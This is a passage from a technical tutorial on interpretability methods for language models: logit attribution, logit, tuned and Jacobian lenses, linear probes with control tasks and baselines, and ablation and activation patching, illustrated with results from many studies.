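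To test whether layer 2 would write the same opposing output whatever the early head did, the researchers subtracted the early head's output from the value inputs of the erasing heads, which determine what those heads copy. The median ratio after layer 2's attention was then 0.91, compared with 0.12 in the normal run, so most of the erasure depended on the later heads reading the early head's output.

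Attribution counts the early head's output and its later erasure as separate contributions. Across 30 text samples, Janiak and colleagues took the model's top two tokens at every position and measured how much the early head contributed to the difference between their logits. They also measured the contribution from the part of the erasing heads' output that responded to the early head. The two contributions were strongly anti-correlated (r = −0.702). For each unit the early head contributed, the erasing heads removed about 0.61.

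They also wrote four prompts on which the early head appears to matter. For "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model prefers "bottom" to "top" by 1.07 logits, and attribution assigns a sizeable part of this difference to the early head. But when they fed the head unrelated text, its attributed contribution hardly changed in any of 300 trials, while the contributions of the four other heads that contributed most on these prompts changed a lot.

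Janiak and colleagues conclude that the early head does not directly contribute to the four predictions. Their test supports only the narrower claim that its contribution doesn't depend on the prompt. A constant push towards "bottom" would pass it too, and the erasing heads leave part of the early head's output in place. The study covers only one head in one small model, but it shows that a large bar in an attribution chart may belong to a component with little net effect on the output.

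Erasure could also mislead an analyst looking for an unspoken answer. An early head might write the correct answer along the margin direction, an intermediate component might use it, and later heads might then erase it. A layer total that includes both the writing and erasing heads would be close to zero, and the final state would hold almost nothing of what the first head wrote. To detect this, the analyst can track the projection ratio through the layers for any component with a large output. Janiak and colleagues also recommend checking attribution against activation patching and testing prompts with different correct tokens, since averaging over these prompts can remove constant contributions.

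### When the effect runs through later components

In the second version of the worked example, the head's zero conceals a total effect of 1.5. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, gives the general form. If *a* is a head's output and *R*(*a*) is everything that later computation adds to the stream, then, leaving out normalisation,

$$\text{logits} = W_U\,a + W_U\,R(a)$$

Wendler labels the first term the direct effect and the second the indirect effect. The second label is slightly imprecise, because later layers would write something even if the head's output were removed. The head's own indirect effect is the difference *W<sub>U</sub>*(*R*(*a*) − *R*(0)). *R*(0) can't be calculated from the final state of the original run, so finding it requires another run of the model with the head's output removed.

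Gao and Gao measured this kind of relay in Qwen3-4B-Base. Certain heads in the upper layers, which they call "readers", attend from the answer position to the labels in the examples and copy the ones that match the new sentence. For prompts with six examples and unusual words as labels, they made a second version in which one example sentence belonged to the other class. This change moved the margin by −1.80. Transplanting only the outputs of twenty readers from the second version into the first moved it by −1.08.

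They then repeated the transplant while keeping the inputs of all attention heads in layers 30 to 35 at their original values, so that the transplant could not change those heads' outputs. The effect shrank to −0.81, and to −0.39 when the inputs of the MLPs in those layers were fixed as well. So only about a third of the readers' effect reached the logits without going through the heads and MLPs in these late layers, and the MLPs passed on more of it than the heads did.

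Llama-3.2-3B showed no such relay. The same transplant changed its margin by −0.86, and holding the late inputs fixed did not reduce the effect. The gap between direct contribution and total effect can therefore differ between two models even on the same task.

The gap tends to favour late layers, which have fewer components after them to pass their output on. In the model that *Through the Looking Glass* examines, the later half of the layers contributed about twice as much directly as the earlier half. Yet removing the top 16 components in the later half changed 32 per cent of predictions, and removing the top 16 in the earlier half changed 29 per cent. A chart with all its large bars in the last few layers may therefore show where the model adds to the answer's logit rather than where it computes the answer.

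*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) uses direct contributions only to rank heads. It does not assume that their sum predicts the effect of intervening on those heads, because the normalisation and the later layers can respond non-linearly.

### When no single path favours the right token

The margin compares two tokens that the analyst has chosen. The analyst can also look at each component's effect on the full vocabulary, but there may be no component that puts the right answer first, even when the model answers correctly.

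For the Anthropic study *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a transformer whose logits are easy to split. It has one layer, four attention heads, 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It has no normalisation, so the split is exact without freezing any scale. Each logit is the sum of a direct path from the current token and its position, a path through attention and a path through the MLP.

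Given "ACETYLCHOLIN", the model correctly predicts "E", but the direct path adds most to the token "Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the MLP path to "ATION". "E" wins because all three paths score it fairly highly. With made-up numbers, if each path adds 5 to its own top token, 3 to "E" and 0 to the other two paths' top tokens, the totals are 9 for "E" and 5 for each of the other three tokens.

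Some of these odd preferences look like side effects of a narrow residual stream. The links between thousands of tokens have to pass through a stream of only 256 numbers, so useful links can create spurious ones. Turner and colleagues call a link an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. The largest link from "IN" on the direct path is to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data, so this link makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output.

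To tell such links from useful ones, the researchers measured helpfulness, the average rise in the model's loss when they remove a link. They also used a cheaper measure, effectiveness, which estimates how much a link changes the output probabilities. For a link that adds *a* to the logit of one token with probability *p*, it is the average over the training text of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p\,(1-p)\,a^2$$

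The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is tiny when the token is very unlikely. A link that adds 3 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.0001 scores about 0.00045, while one that adds 1 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.3 scores 0.105. The link from "IN" to "utions" scored around a thousand times lower than the most effective links from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness moved "E" to second place, behind "T".

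Removing the least effective 70 per cent of links raised the loss by only about 0.01. Effectiveness was less reliable in the middle of its range, where helpful and harmful links were mixed. Turner and colleagues warn that neither measure scales well to frontier models, and a one-layer model can't show how often the same thing happens in deep ones.

When the model answers wrongly, a component that appears to promote nonsense may therefore still add to the correct token's logit. An analyst who keeps only the components that rank the correct token first could discard all three paths in this model. It is better to measure how much each component contributes to the logit margin between the correct token and a competitor that had a real chance of being the output.

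## Reading the answer from each layer and token position

To find out whether the correct answer was readable at an earlier layer or at another token, the analyst applies a lens or a probe to the state at every layer and token position. Attribution cannot show this because it only divides up the final state at the answer position.

### Building the grid

The analyst runs the model once on the prompt and stores the residual-stream state at every token position, after the embedding and after each layer. These states form a grid with one column per token, one row for the embedding and one row for each layer. For a 200-token prompt in Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, the grid has 37 rows and 200 columns, or 7,400 states of 4,096 numbers each. The analyst then uses a readout method to turn each state into a score for the answer.

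A lens scores the whole vocabulary in every cell, which would produce 1.1 billion scores for this grid. It is enough to process one row at a time and keep only the scores and ranks of the tokens of interest, plus the top few tokens in each cell. In the formulas below, *h<sub>l</sub>* is the state after layer *l* at one position.

### The logit lens

As a formula, the logit lens is

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_l) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_l)$$

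It needs no training data. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, show what it leaves out. If *F<sub>k</sub>* is everything that layer *k* adds to the stream, the model's real logits are

$$W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\Big(h_l + \sum_{k>l} F_k\Big)$$

and the lens sets the sum to zero.

The lens is closely related to attribution. With root-mean-square normalisation, let *s<sub>l</sub>* be the scale of the state after layer *l* and *s* the scale of the final state. The lens's margin at the answer position is then

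$$M_l = \frac{s}{s_l}\sum_{i \le l} D_i$$

where the sum covers the direct contributions of all components up to layer *l*. The lens therefore has the same blind spot as attribution: it misses an answer that only a later layer converts into a form the unembedding can use.

The lens sets the later updates to zero, which can cause errors because those updates are often not small. Later layers may add a similar vector on every prompt, which the lens omits, and the directions that carry information can change from layer to layer. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that additive updates are a weaker property than linearity, so the lens isn't valid just because layers add to the stream.

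Belrose and colleagues found that the lens made large errors in some models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, they compared the average probability that the lens and the model each gave to every token. In most layers, the two distributions differed by 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the final predictions of the 160-million-parameter and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models differed by only 0.0068 bits. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers.

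### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues corrected for these changes with an affine map (a matrix and a constant vector) for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}(h_l) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

They kept the model fixed and trained each map to make the lens's probabilities match the model's final ones, by minimising the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. This requires ordinary text but no labelled answers. They trained for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or 66 million tokens in total. The trained lens was less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better.

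The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, so it may hide an answer that the model encodes but does not output. For example, if a model outputs "4" when the correct count is "3", the tuned lens fits best when it shows "4" at every layer.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a prompt that required the model to identify Mars before naming its colour, the tuned lens's top token was "red" from 38 per cent of the way through the network onwards. "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks in the tuned lens, although the logit lens ranked it first in some upper layers. In roughly the first third of the network, almost all of the difference between the two lenses came from the constant *b<sub>l</sub>*, which is the same for every input.

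The choice between these two lenses doesn't always matter. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of when open models can explain closed ones, replaced the logit lens with tuned lenses on 100 yes-or-no reading questions and found that its results changed little. The check used only one random seed.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues proposed a different correction. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here it gives the change in each entry of a final state when an entry of an earlier state changes very slightly. They average this matrix over prompts, over source positions *t* and over all positions *t′* from *t* onwards:

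$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right], \qquad \text{JacobianLens}(h_l) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_l h_l)$$

If *J<sub>l</sub>* is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. The standard recipe computes the matrices from 1,000 unlabeled text sequences of 128 tokens, but the lens outperformed the other two with as few as ten sequences. Each sequence needs one backward pass per entry of the final state, so ten sequences would take 40,960 passes in Qwen3-8B. Software can run these passes in batches. The same matrices then work on any prompt.

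The Jacobian lens's average over later positions matters most in the columns before the answer position. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026) gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model recalls basketball at the token "Jordan", where the next token is "plays". At that position, the logit lens measures support for the next token, while the Jacobian lens also includes the state's effect on what the model may output later. Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, writes that in Gurnee and colleagues' tests, versions of the Jacobian lens limited to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens.

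The average is also a weakness, since *J<sub>l</sub>* is not the Jacobian for the prompt under study. If the model uses a route from the answer to the output only in rare contexts, that route has little weight in the average. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) tries to reduce this problem by sorting each layer's states into eight clusters and averaging the Jacobian separately within each. All three lenses are also limited to single tokens, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. An answer without a single-token name may not show up clearly.

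The lens is also least reliable in early layers. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, compared it with a linear regression that predicts the average later final state, *y*, from the current state. They show that if the states follow a Gaussian distribution, the average Jacobian equals the regression slope:

$$\mathbb{E}[J(h)] = \mathrm{Cov}(y,h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

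For other distributions, the average Jacobian and the regression slope can differ. Suppose a one-dimensional state is +1 or −1 with equal probability and the later layers compute its cube. The derivative is 3 at both points, so the average Jacobian is 3, but the regression line through the two points has a slope of 1. Yan and colleagues found that in Qwen3-8B, the gap between Jacobian and regression shrank towards the last layers, as did the error that any linear map makes.

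Yan and colleagues treat this gap as a bias, but it may also be useful. Nanda argues that a regression picks up whatever tends to follow from a concept, including conclusions that the model computes only in later layers, while a Jacobian stays closer to what the current state encodes. The two methods would give the same result on Gaussian states, so Nanda's argument depends on the departure from a Gaussian that Yan and colleagues count as an error.

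### The linear probe

A probe learns the answer from labelled examples. For a count from 1 to 9, it can be a classifier with one vector *v<sub>k</sub>* and one constant *c<sub>k</sub>* per digit:

$$P(\text{answer}=k \mid h_l) = \frac{e^{\,v_k\cdot h_l + c_k}}{\sum_j e^{\,v_j\cdot h_l + c_j}}$$

The analyst needs many prompts with known answers and trains a separate probe for each layer and position. The positions must correspond across prompts, for example "the last mention of the animal" instead of "token 57". In Qwen3-8B, each probe that distinguishes nine digits has 36,873 parameters. If there are fewer training prompts than dimensions in the state, a probe can usually fit even random labels. Only its accuracy on new prompts is then informative, and interpreting that accuracy requires further controls.

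Probes have the opposite weakness to the logit lens, because they can use any direction that predicts the answer, even one the model doesn't use. According to a teaching chapter from the Bau Lab, a probe's results may not reflect how the model does its own task, and a probe also needs a predefined set of labels. It therefore can't reveal an answer outside those labels.

A probe may do part of the computation itself. If a state stores the numbers 3 and 4 in two separate entries, a probe that adds the entries will output 7, even though the model has not added them. An experiment on multiplication in Qwen2.5-7B suggests that this can happen. A probe for the answer's digits was about as confident at layer 5 as at layer 20, but the experimenter doubted that the model had computed anything by layer 5. The probe may have been making an informed guess from information about the numbers being multiplied.

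### The four readers on a small example

The lenses give different results on the earlier four-dimensional example. Before the later MLP, the state is (0.3, 1.1, 3, 0) when the answer is 7 and (0.3, 1.1, −3, 0) when it is 5. The first version of the model leaves this state unchanged, while the second, which answers correctly, adds half of the third entry to the first entry. The table gives each lens's margin for "7" over "5" before the later MLP, assuming that the tuned lens fits perfectly.

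| Reader | First version, answer 7 | First version, answer 5 | Second version, answer 7 | Second version, answer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Tuned lens | −0.8 | −0.8 | +0.7 | −2.3 |
| Jacobian lens | −0.8 | −0.8 | +0.7 | −2.3 |
| Probe on the third entry | reads 7 | reads 5 | reads 7 | reads 5 |

The logit lens is flat in both versions, and the probe is right in both, so neither shows which version will output the answer. The Jacobian lens does, because the second version's *J<sub>l</sub>* includes the path from the third entry to the first. The lens matches the final margin exactly only because this MLP is linear.

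The first version also shows that the answer can be present even when the Jacobian lens is flat. A flat lens means that no later layer, on average, carries the answer to the output.

### How well the lenses work in practice

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt requires the model to work out a known concept that is neither in the text nor the next token. A lens counts as recovering the concept if the concept ranks among its top *k* tokens at any layer, and they combined the results over a range of *k*.

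The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step facts and for concepts that a passage evokes without naming, and larger for multilingual prompts, arithmetic, rhymes and misspelled words. The tuned lens did worst and recovered almost nothing on the two sets where the next token was a full stop or a line break. On two-step facts, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the concept changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the direction from either of the other lenses.

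The tuned lens best predicted the model's own next token at every depth, and the Jacobian lens did worst. The ranking of the lenses therefore depends on whether the analyst wants to predict the output or find something else in the state.

What a lens recovers also depends on depth. In Sonnet 4.5, no lens gave meaningful results in the first third of the layers. From about 38 to 58 per cent of the depth, the Jacobian lens recovered concepts that the logit lens mostly missed. The two lenses then converged, and in the last few layers all three lenses showed the next token.

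The developers of the Jacobian lens ran these tests on their own company's models. The prompts all involve concepts that the model is likely to need for its output. The tests don't cover cases where the model encodes the correct final answer but doesn't output it, so the results apply to those cases only indirectly.

Nanda and two junior researchers repeated some of the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, fitting the lens on 25 sequences. The results for multilingual prompts and misspelled words replicated. The results for evoked concepts scored poorly, but Nanda counts them as a success because related words ranked high and the test accepted only one answer per prompt. The poetry and arithmetic results did not replicate, which he thinks could be due to experimental error or a weaker model.

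The results for two-step facts were ambiguous. In one test, the researchers swapped the direction for an intermediate concept, such as "France", for that of another country and checked whether the model then named the other country's capital. This worked to some extent, but swapping the directions for the capitals always worked better. The vectors for "France" and "Paris" may overlap, in which case the first swap would change the answer directly, without the intermediate step. Nanda still accepts the paper's main claims, but only two of the six sets replicated without qualification.

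An independent test on GPT-2 was less favorable to the Jacobian lens. In GPT-2 small, it ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested. In GPT-2 medium, it ranked the token lower at 22 of 23 layers and nearly tied with the logit lens at the other. Fitting the Jacobian lens for GPT-2 small on 150 sequences instead of 30 made no real difference.

This is consistent with the original study, which also found the Jacobian lens worst at predicting the next token. The lens was also worse at predicting the tokens one to five positions later, which is harder to reconcile with the study because the lens's average over later positions is meant to capture such effects. But neither measure tests for concepts that the model never outputs, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2.

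The GPT-2 test also shows that the Jacobian lens's results depend on how it is fitted. Leaving the first 32 positions of each sequence out of the average improved the lens's typical rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) skipped the first 16 positions and found that a lens fitted to the last state failed on models that run the same layers repeatedly, so it fitted lenses to nearer states instead.

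Some of the noise in early layers comes from the lens itself. A modified Jacobian lens holds the normalisation scale fixed when it computes derivatives and simplifies the MLP derivatives. Given "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the modified lens showed "Japan" at the word "sushi" from layer 2, whereas the standard lens first showed it at layer 14. The modification had no advantage in the smallest models tested. An early "Japan" could be a simple association with sushi rather than the first step towards "Tokyo".

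### Rank, log-probability and margin

Rank is easy to understand and does not depend on the scale of the logits. In Qwen3-8B's vocabulary, a rank of 500 is within the top 0.4 per cent, so a logarithmic axis is best for plotting rank. But rank is insensitive near the top, where an answer can stay second while its gap to the top-ranked token grows from 0.1 to 5 logits.

Log-probability shows that gap, but it also falls when unrelated tokens become more likely. If the lens gives a line break a higher logit, the log-probabilities of "3" and "4" both drop, although the difference between them hasn't changed.

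The margin avoids this problem and links the grid to attribution, but its size depends on the scale of the state. If the scale doubles between two layers and nothing changes along the margin direction, a margin of 2 falls to 1. Plotting *s<sub>l</sub>M<sub>l</sub>* removes this effect because, by the earlier formula, this product is proportional to the running total of direct contributions. The product is worth plotting alongside the rank. For a probe, the equivalent is its accuracy on new prompts or the log-probability of the correct answer.

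Each of these needs a baseline, because some tokens score well everywhere. In the GPT-2 test, one altered version of the Jacobian lens appeared to beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, but across 60 prompts its top token was always one of nine filler tokens such as commas and spaces. A good baseline is the same answer token's score on similar prompts with a different correct answer.

Taking a token's best rank from any cell in the grid of layers and positions makes a high rank by chance more likely. If ranks were random and independent, a given token would reach the top ten in at least one of 7,400 cells about 39 per cent of the time. The analyst should therefore fix the layers and positions in advance or search the baseline prompts in the same way.

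*Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of AI agents that give in to a majority, searches only the last prompt token and leaves out the last layer because either lens gives the model's output there. For each name, it takes the best rank among the first tokens of the name's main words, excluding tokens that two candidates share. It also refits the lens for Gemma because the ready-made one came from the base model and the study uses the instruction-tuned version.

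### How to interpret common profiles

In a **late rise**, the correct answer ranks low at the answer position until the last few layers, then climbs. The model may have computed the answer late, or earlier in a form that the logit lens can't decode. If the Jacobian lens or a probe finds the answer in much earlier layers, early computation becomes more plausible, though a probe may compute part of the answer itself.

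Joshua Batson of Anthropic tested the timing by patching Qwen2.5-7B on problems such as 7 × 24 = 168. He replaced the states at the equals sign and the answer's digits with states from problems that had other answers. In one version, he used the average state over all problems with a given digit in a given place, which largely removes information about the particular numbers multiplied. Patching at layer 20 rarely made the model produce the patched-in answer. The effect rose from layer 22 and was complete by layer 24, where the logit lens output had barely begun to change.

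The state at layer 24 therefore already determined the answer, and an analyst relying on the logit lens would have concluded that the computation happened later than it did. Batson suggests that a change of coordinates might make the answer readable at layer 24. A probe at layer 20 predicted the final digit 51 per cent of the time, so in this case it detected information at an earlier layer than those where patching had much effect.

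If the answer ranks high in the middle layers and drops before the output, later components may have lowered its logit. Attribution can check this by testing whether those layers make negative contributions. But the answer's rank can also fall because other tokens' logits rose, and its margin can shrink because the residual stream's scale grew. A drop only in the last row suggests that the final normalisation was applied twice.

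The fall may also be harmless, since an intermediate result such as "Mars" should be replaced by "red" once the model has used it. So a fall is evidence of suppression only if the token is the answer itself and the components that lower it also raise its competitor.

**When probe accuracy is high but the logit lens stays flat**, the answer may lie in a direction that no later layer carries to the output, or later layers may still convert it into a form the output can use, as they seem to in Batson's example. The model may also never have computed the answer, and the probe may have computed it from other information in the activations. Comparing the probe with a Jacobian lens helps distinguish the first two possibilities, but only an intervention can show whether the model uses the direction the probe found.

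If the answer is readable at some earlier token but not at the answer position, the analyst should first rule out trivial causes. For example, if the passage contains the word "three", the lens may show "three" at that word, or just before it as the predicted next token, even if the model never counted anything.

Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, show why the whole grid matters. They trained two kinds of small transformer that apply the same three layers repeatedly, so the rows of the grid represent repetitions as well as layers. Each model had to follow a chain of relations from one entity to another. They trained the models only on the final answer, but they knew every intermediate entity.

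In one kind of model, an analyst could use the logit lens to read each intermediate entity with perfect accuracy at the answer position, but with low accuracy at the nearby relation tokens. In the other kind, each intermediate entity was readable at the position of its own relation, and the sequence of readable entities moved along the prompt with each repetition. On chains longer than any in training, the last two intermediate entities still reached probabilities of about 0.90 to 0.92. These figures are each position's highest value over all repetitions, because an entity could become less readable after its peak. An analyst who looked only at the second model's answer position, or only at its last repetition, would miss much of the computation.

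Liang and colleagues tested whether the second model used those earlier states. They replaced the state at position 5 with the state from a prompt with a different starting entity but the same relations. In 73.4 per cent of 64 queries, the final output changed to the answer that the new entity implied, nine steps further along the chain. This suggests that the second model used the entity at position 5 to compute the answer, even though the entity was not readable at the answer position.

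## Testing whether the decoded answer is the model's own and whether it is used

A probe that recovers the right answer from a hidden state may have computed the answer itself, so controls on the probe are needed to test for this. Even if the model did compute the answer, it may not use it, and interventions in the model's computation test whether it does.

### Shuffled labels and control tasks

The simplest control is to train the same kind of probe on shuffled labels, so that each hidden state is paired with the answer to some other prompt. On new prompts, this control probe should do no better than guessing based on how common each answer is. *Refit the Probe* (2026) applied this control to models that track a running property of a sequence. On parity (whether a running total is odd or even), the control probes averaged 49.8 to 50.2 per cent accuracy, while the real probes reached 99.97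 to 100 per cent.

If a shuffled-label probe beats guessing, the evaluation has a fault, such as the same prompt appearing in both the training and test sets. But if the probe does no better than guessing, that is weak evidence, because shuffled labels contain no pattern that any probe could apply to new prompts. The control therefore can't measure how much a probe can learn by itself.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed random labels that do follow a rule. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the states of ELMo, an older language model that is not a transformer. In their control task, each word in the vocabulary has one of the 45 part-of-speech labels, chosen at random, and keeps it in every sentence. A probe can learn this only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the difference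 between the two accuracies:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of only 4.5. The more flexible probe was barely more accurate on the real task, and its accuracy is much weaker evidence of what the states contain. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points.

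Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second. In a grid of layers and positions, the cell with the highest probe accuracy may just be the one where the prompt's words are easiest to identify.

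In a counting experiment, the analyst could give each animal a fixed random number, so that every passage about cats is labeled 7 and every passage about dogs is labeled 2. A probe that predicts these labels well can identify the animal. Identifying the animal would also help it predict the real counts if, say, passages about sheep tend to have higher counts.

The control should preserve any shortcut the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which states from a model's written reasoning would recover the answer in a patching experiment. Patching in earlier states recovered the answer more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control gave all the states at a position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which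 kept each position's success rate but removed any other pattern. The real probes beat the second control by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. In the counting task, passage length is a similar shortcut, so the analyst could shuffle the counts among passages of equal length.

A probe can be highly selective even when the representation does not encode the property, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that it does. The probe in the earlier example, which itself adds a stored 3 and 4, would be highly selective because no such calculation gives the random labels of a control task.

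Low selectivity can also be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probing method that scored 74.48 per cent on a control task. That score would make the method look unselective, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation can't contain anything about random labels. Each label depends on the word, so a state that identifies the word already contains the information the probe needs to predict the label.

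### Baselines without access to the hidden states

A probe should also beat predictors that don't use the model's hidden states. One baseline uses only features of the prompt, such as its length or the number of times "cat" occurs. If it predicts the count as well as the probe does, the probe's accuracy is not evidence that the model computed the count.

The second baseline uses only the answer the model wrote. If a model always wrote one more than the true count, a lookup table from written answers to true counts would be perfectly accurate. A probe at the answer position could succeed the same way, by decoding the wrong answer the model is about to write and subtracting one.

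In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found that a baseline of this kind can match or beat probes. They asked models to write the conclusion of a logical argument, then trained probes on the hidden states to predict whether the conclusion was correct. Their baseline used ten features of the written text, including its length, format and completeness. They compared the probes and the baseline by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct conclusion gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one.

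When keyword overlap determined which answers were correct, the ten written features had an AUC of 0.870 in a transfer test and the probes had 0.856. When two language models judged the answers instead, the written features for a 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.947 under a strict definition of correctness and 0.970 under a lenient one, while the probes scored 0.818 and 0.837. Combining the two sets of features didn't help. The tested models often failed visibly, by writing fragments or half a conclusion.

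The labels were part of the problem, because keyword overlap depends on an answer's wording and any hidden state that reflects the wording can predict the overlap. Under the judges' labels, the share of strictly correct answers fell from 15.7 to 5.5 per cent. Probes on states from before the answer did no better, and four features of the problem's difficulty, including the number of premises and the prompt's length, outperformed all of them.

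Villuri and colleagues note that this result doesn't rule out that the hidden states contain information about correctness. It also concerns a different target from the cat-counting case. Text length may indicate that an answer is wrong, but not that the right count is 3. The result therefore weakens claims that a model "knows" it is wrong more than claims that the correct answer is decodable.

### Holding out whole templates

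A random split of the prompts can leave nearly identical examples in the training and test sets. If 1,000 prompts come from 20 templates, the probe is trained on every template and can learn which wordings go with which answers. Testing on each template in turn, after training on the other 19, is safer.

Villuri and colleagues did this in their yes/no test of logical arguments, which used 30 proof structures. They also chose the probe's layer using only the training structures, because picking the layer with the best test score would inflate the result. They computed confidence intervals by resampling whole structures, since prompts that share a structure are not independent.

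Holding out structures doesn't remove every shortcut. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the prompt, a probe still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 when the premises were included. Much of the signal therefore came from how plausible the conclusion sounded. For conclusions that swapped two roles but kept the same words, the AUC was only 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. A probe that still works in cases like these is better evidence that the model computed whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

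### Ablation

To test whether the model uses the information the probe finds, the analyst has to change that information. In ablation, the analyst replaces a component's output with something uninformative, runs the rest of the model, and measures the change in the margin.

The value that replaces a component's output determines what the test removes. Setting the output to zero is simple, but later components may depend on its usual average, so zeroing it can disrupt them for reasons unrelated to the answer. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found zero ablation noisy and used mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average output over a set of reference prompts. This removes the information that varies across those prompts and keeps what they share.

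They studied GPT-2 small on the same kind of two-name sentence that Florencio and Barton used. In one example, Mary and John go to the store, and the model has to complete "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their reference sentences had the same grammar but three unrelated names. Averaging over ordinary task sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, which the model needs for the task. In the counting task, averaging over passages with different counts would remove the count but keep the information that the answer is a digit.

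An analyst can also ablate only the direction that a probe found. *Refit the Probe* argues that this doesn't test whether the information is necessary. The same information may lie along other directions, and training a new probe on the edited states can show whether it does.

### Activation patching

Activation patching substitutes a specific alternative instead of an average. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list several other names for it, including causal tracing and interchange intervention. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the procedure with two prompts and three runs:

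1. Run the source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and store its activations.
2. Run the target prompt, "The Colosseum is in", which the model completes with "Rome".
3. Run the target prompt again, but replace the activation at one layer and position with the stored one.

If the output moves towards "Paris", replacing the activation was enough to cause that change in this context. The analyst can repeat the third run for every layer and position, then compare the resulting map with the lens or probe grid.

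If the output stays the same, the relevant information may have been elsewhere, which is what *PatchLens* takes this result to mean. The model could also hold a second copy of the information, or another component could make up for the change.

Patching the whole state at the answer position after the last layer always gives the source prompt's output, because only the output pathway remains. The informative result is how early a patch starts to produce that output, and at which positions.

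Suppose the model answers incorrectly, writing "4" for a passage with three cats and "6" for one with five. If patching changes the output from "6" to "4", the state carries information that affects the output, but this doesn't show that the model uses the correct count. If the model writes "4" for both passages, a successful patch may leave the written answer unchanged, so the analyst has to measure the logits.

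A patch can also change a single direction. With *v* as a vector of length 1, such as a probe's rescaled weights, the patched state is

$$h' = h_{\text{target}} + \big[(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{target}})\cdot v\big]\,v$$

This is more specific than replacing the whole state, which may differ between the two prompts in many ways besides the answer.

### Path patching and the difference between direct and total effects

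Activation patching measures a total effect, but not the route by which it reaches the output. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, tests one route from a sending head to a receiving component:

1. Run the original prompt and an altered prompt, and store every head's output.
2. Run the original prompt with the sender's output from the altered prompt, holding all other heads at their original outputs. Record what reaches the receiver.
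3. Run the original prompt again, give the receiver the recorded input, and let everything after it respond.

The change in the margin is the sender's effect through that receiver. When the receiver is the logits, the second run already gives the result. Wang and colleagues recompute the MLPs in that run, so their "direct" effect includes effects that pass through MLPs and is slightly broader than the direct contribution in logit attribution. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) later developed the method into a general way of stating and testing claims about which parts of a model cause a behaviour.

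In the names task, Wang and colleagues first looked for heads that directly affected the margin between "Mary" and "John". Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, which the researchers called Name Movers, raised the margin by copying the name they attended to, usually "Mary". Two other heads lowered the margin.

They then patched the paths leading to the Name Movers' queries, the vectors that determine where a head attends. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 had a significant effect through these paths. These heads attend from the end of the sentence to the second "John" and write a signal that reduces the Name Movers' attention to that name. When the researchers patched this signal, the Name Movers attended more to the first "John", and the margin fell.

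An attribution chart would show little for these four heads, although they help decide which name the model outputs. Much of their signal encodes the position of the first "John" in the sentence rather than the name itself, so a lens that scores names could also miss it. The head in the earlier four-dimensional example showed the same pattern.

If the normalisation scale stays fixed, the change in the margin after altering a component *c* is

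$$\Delta M = \Delta D_c + \sum_{i\ \text{after}\ c} \Delta D_i$$

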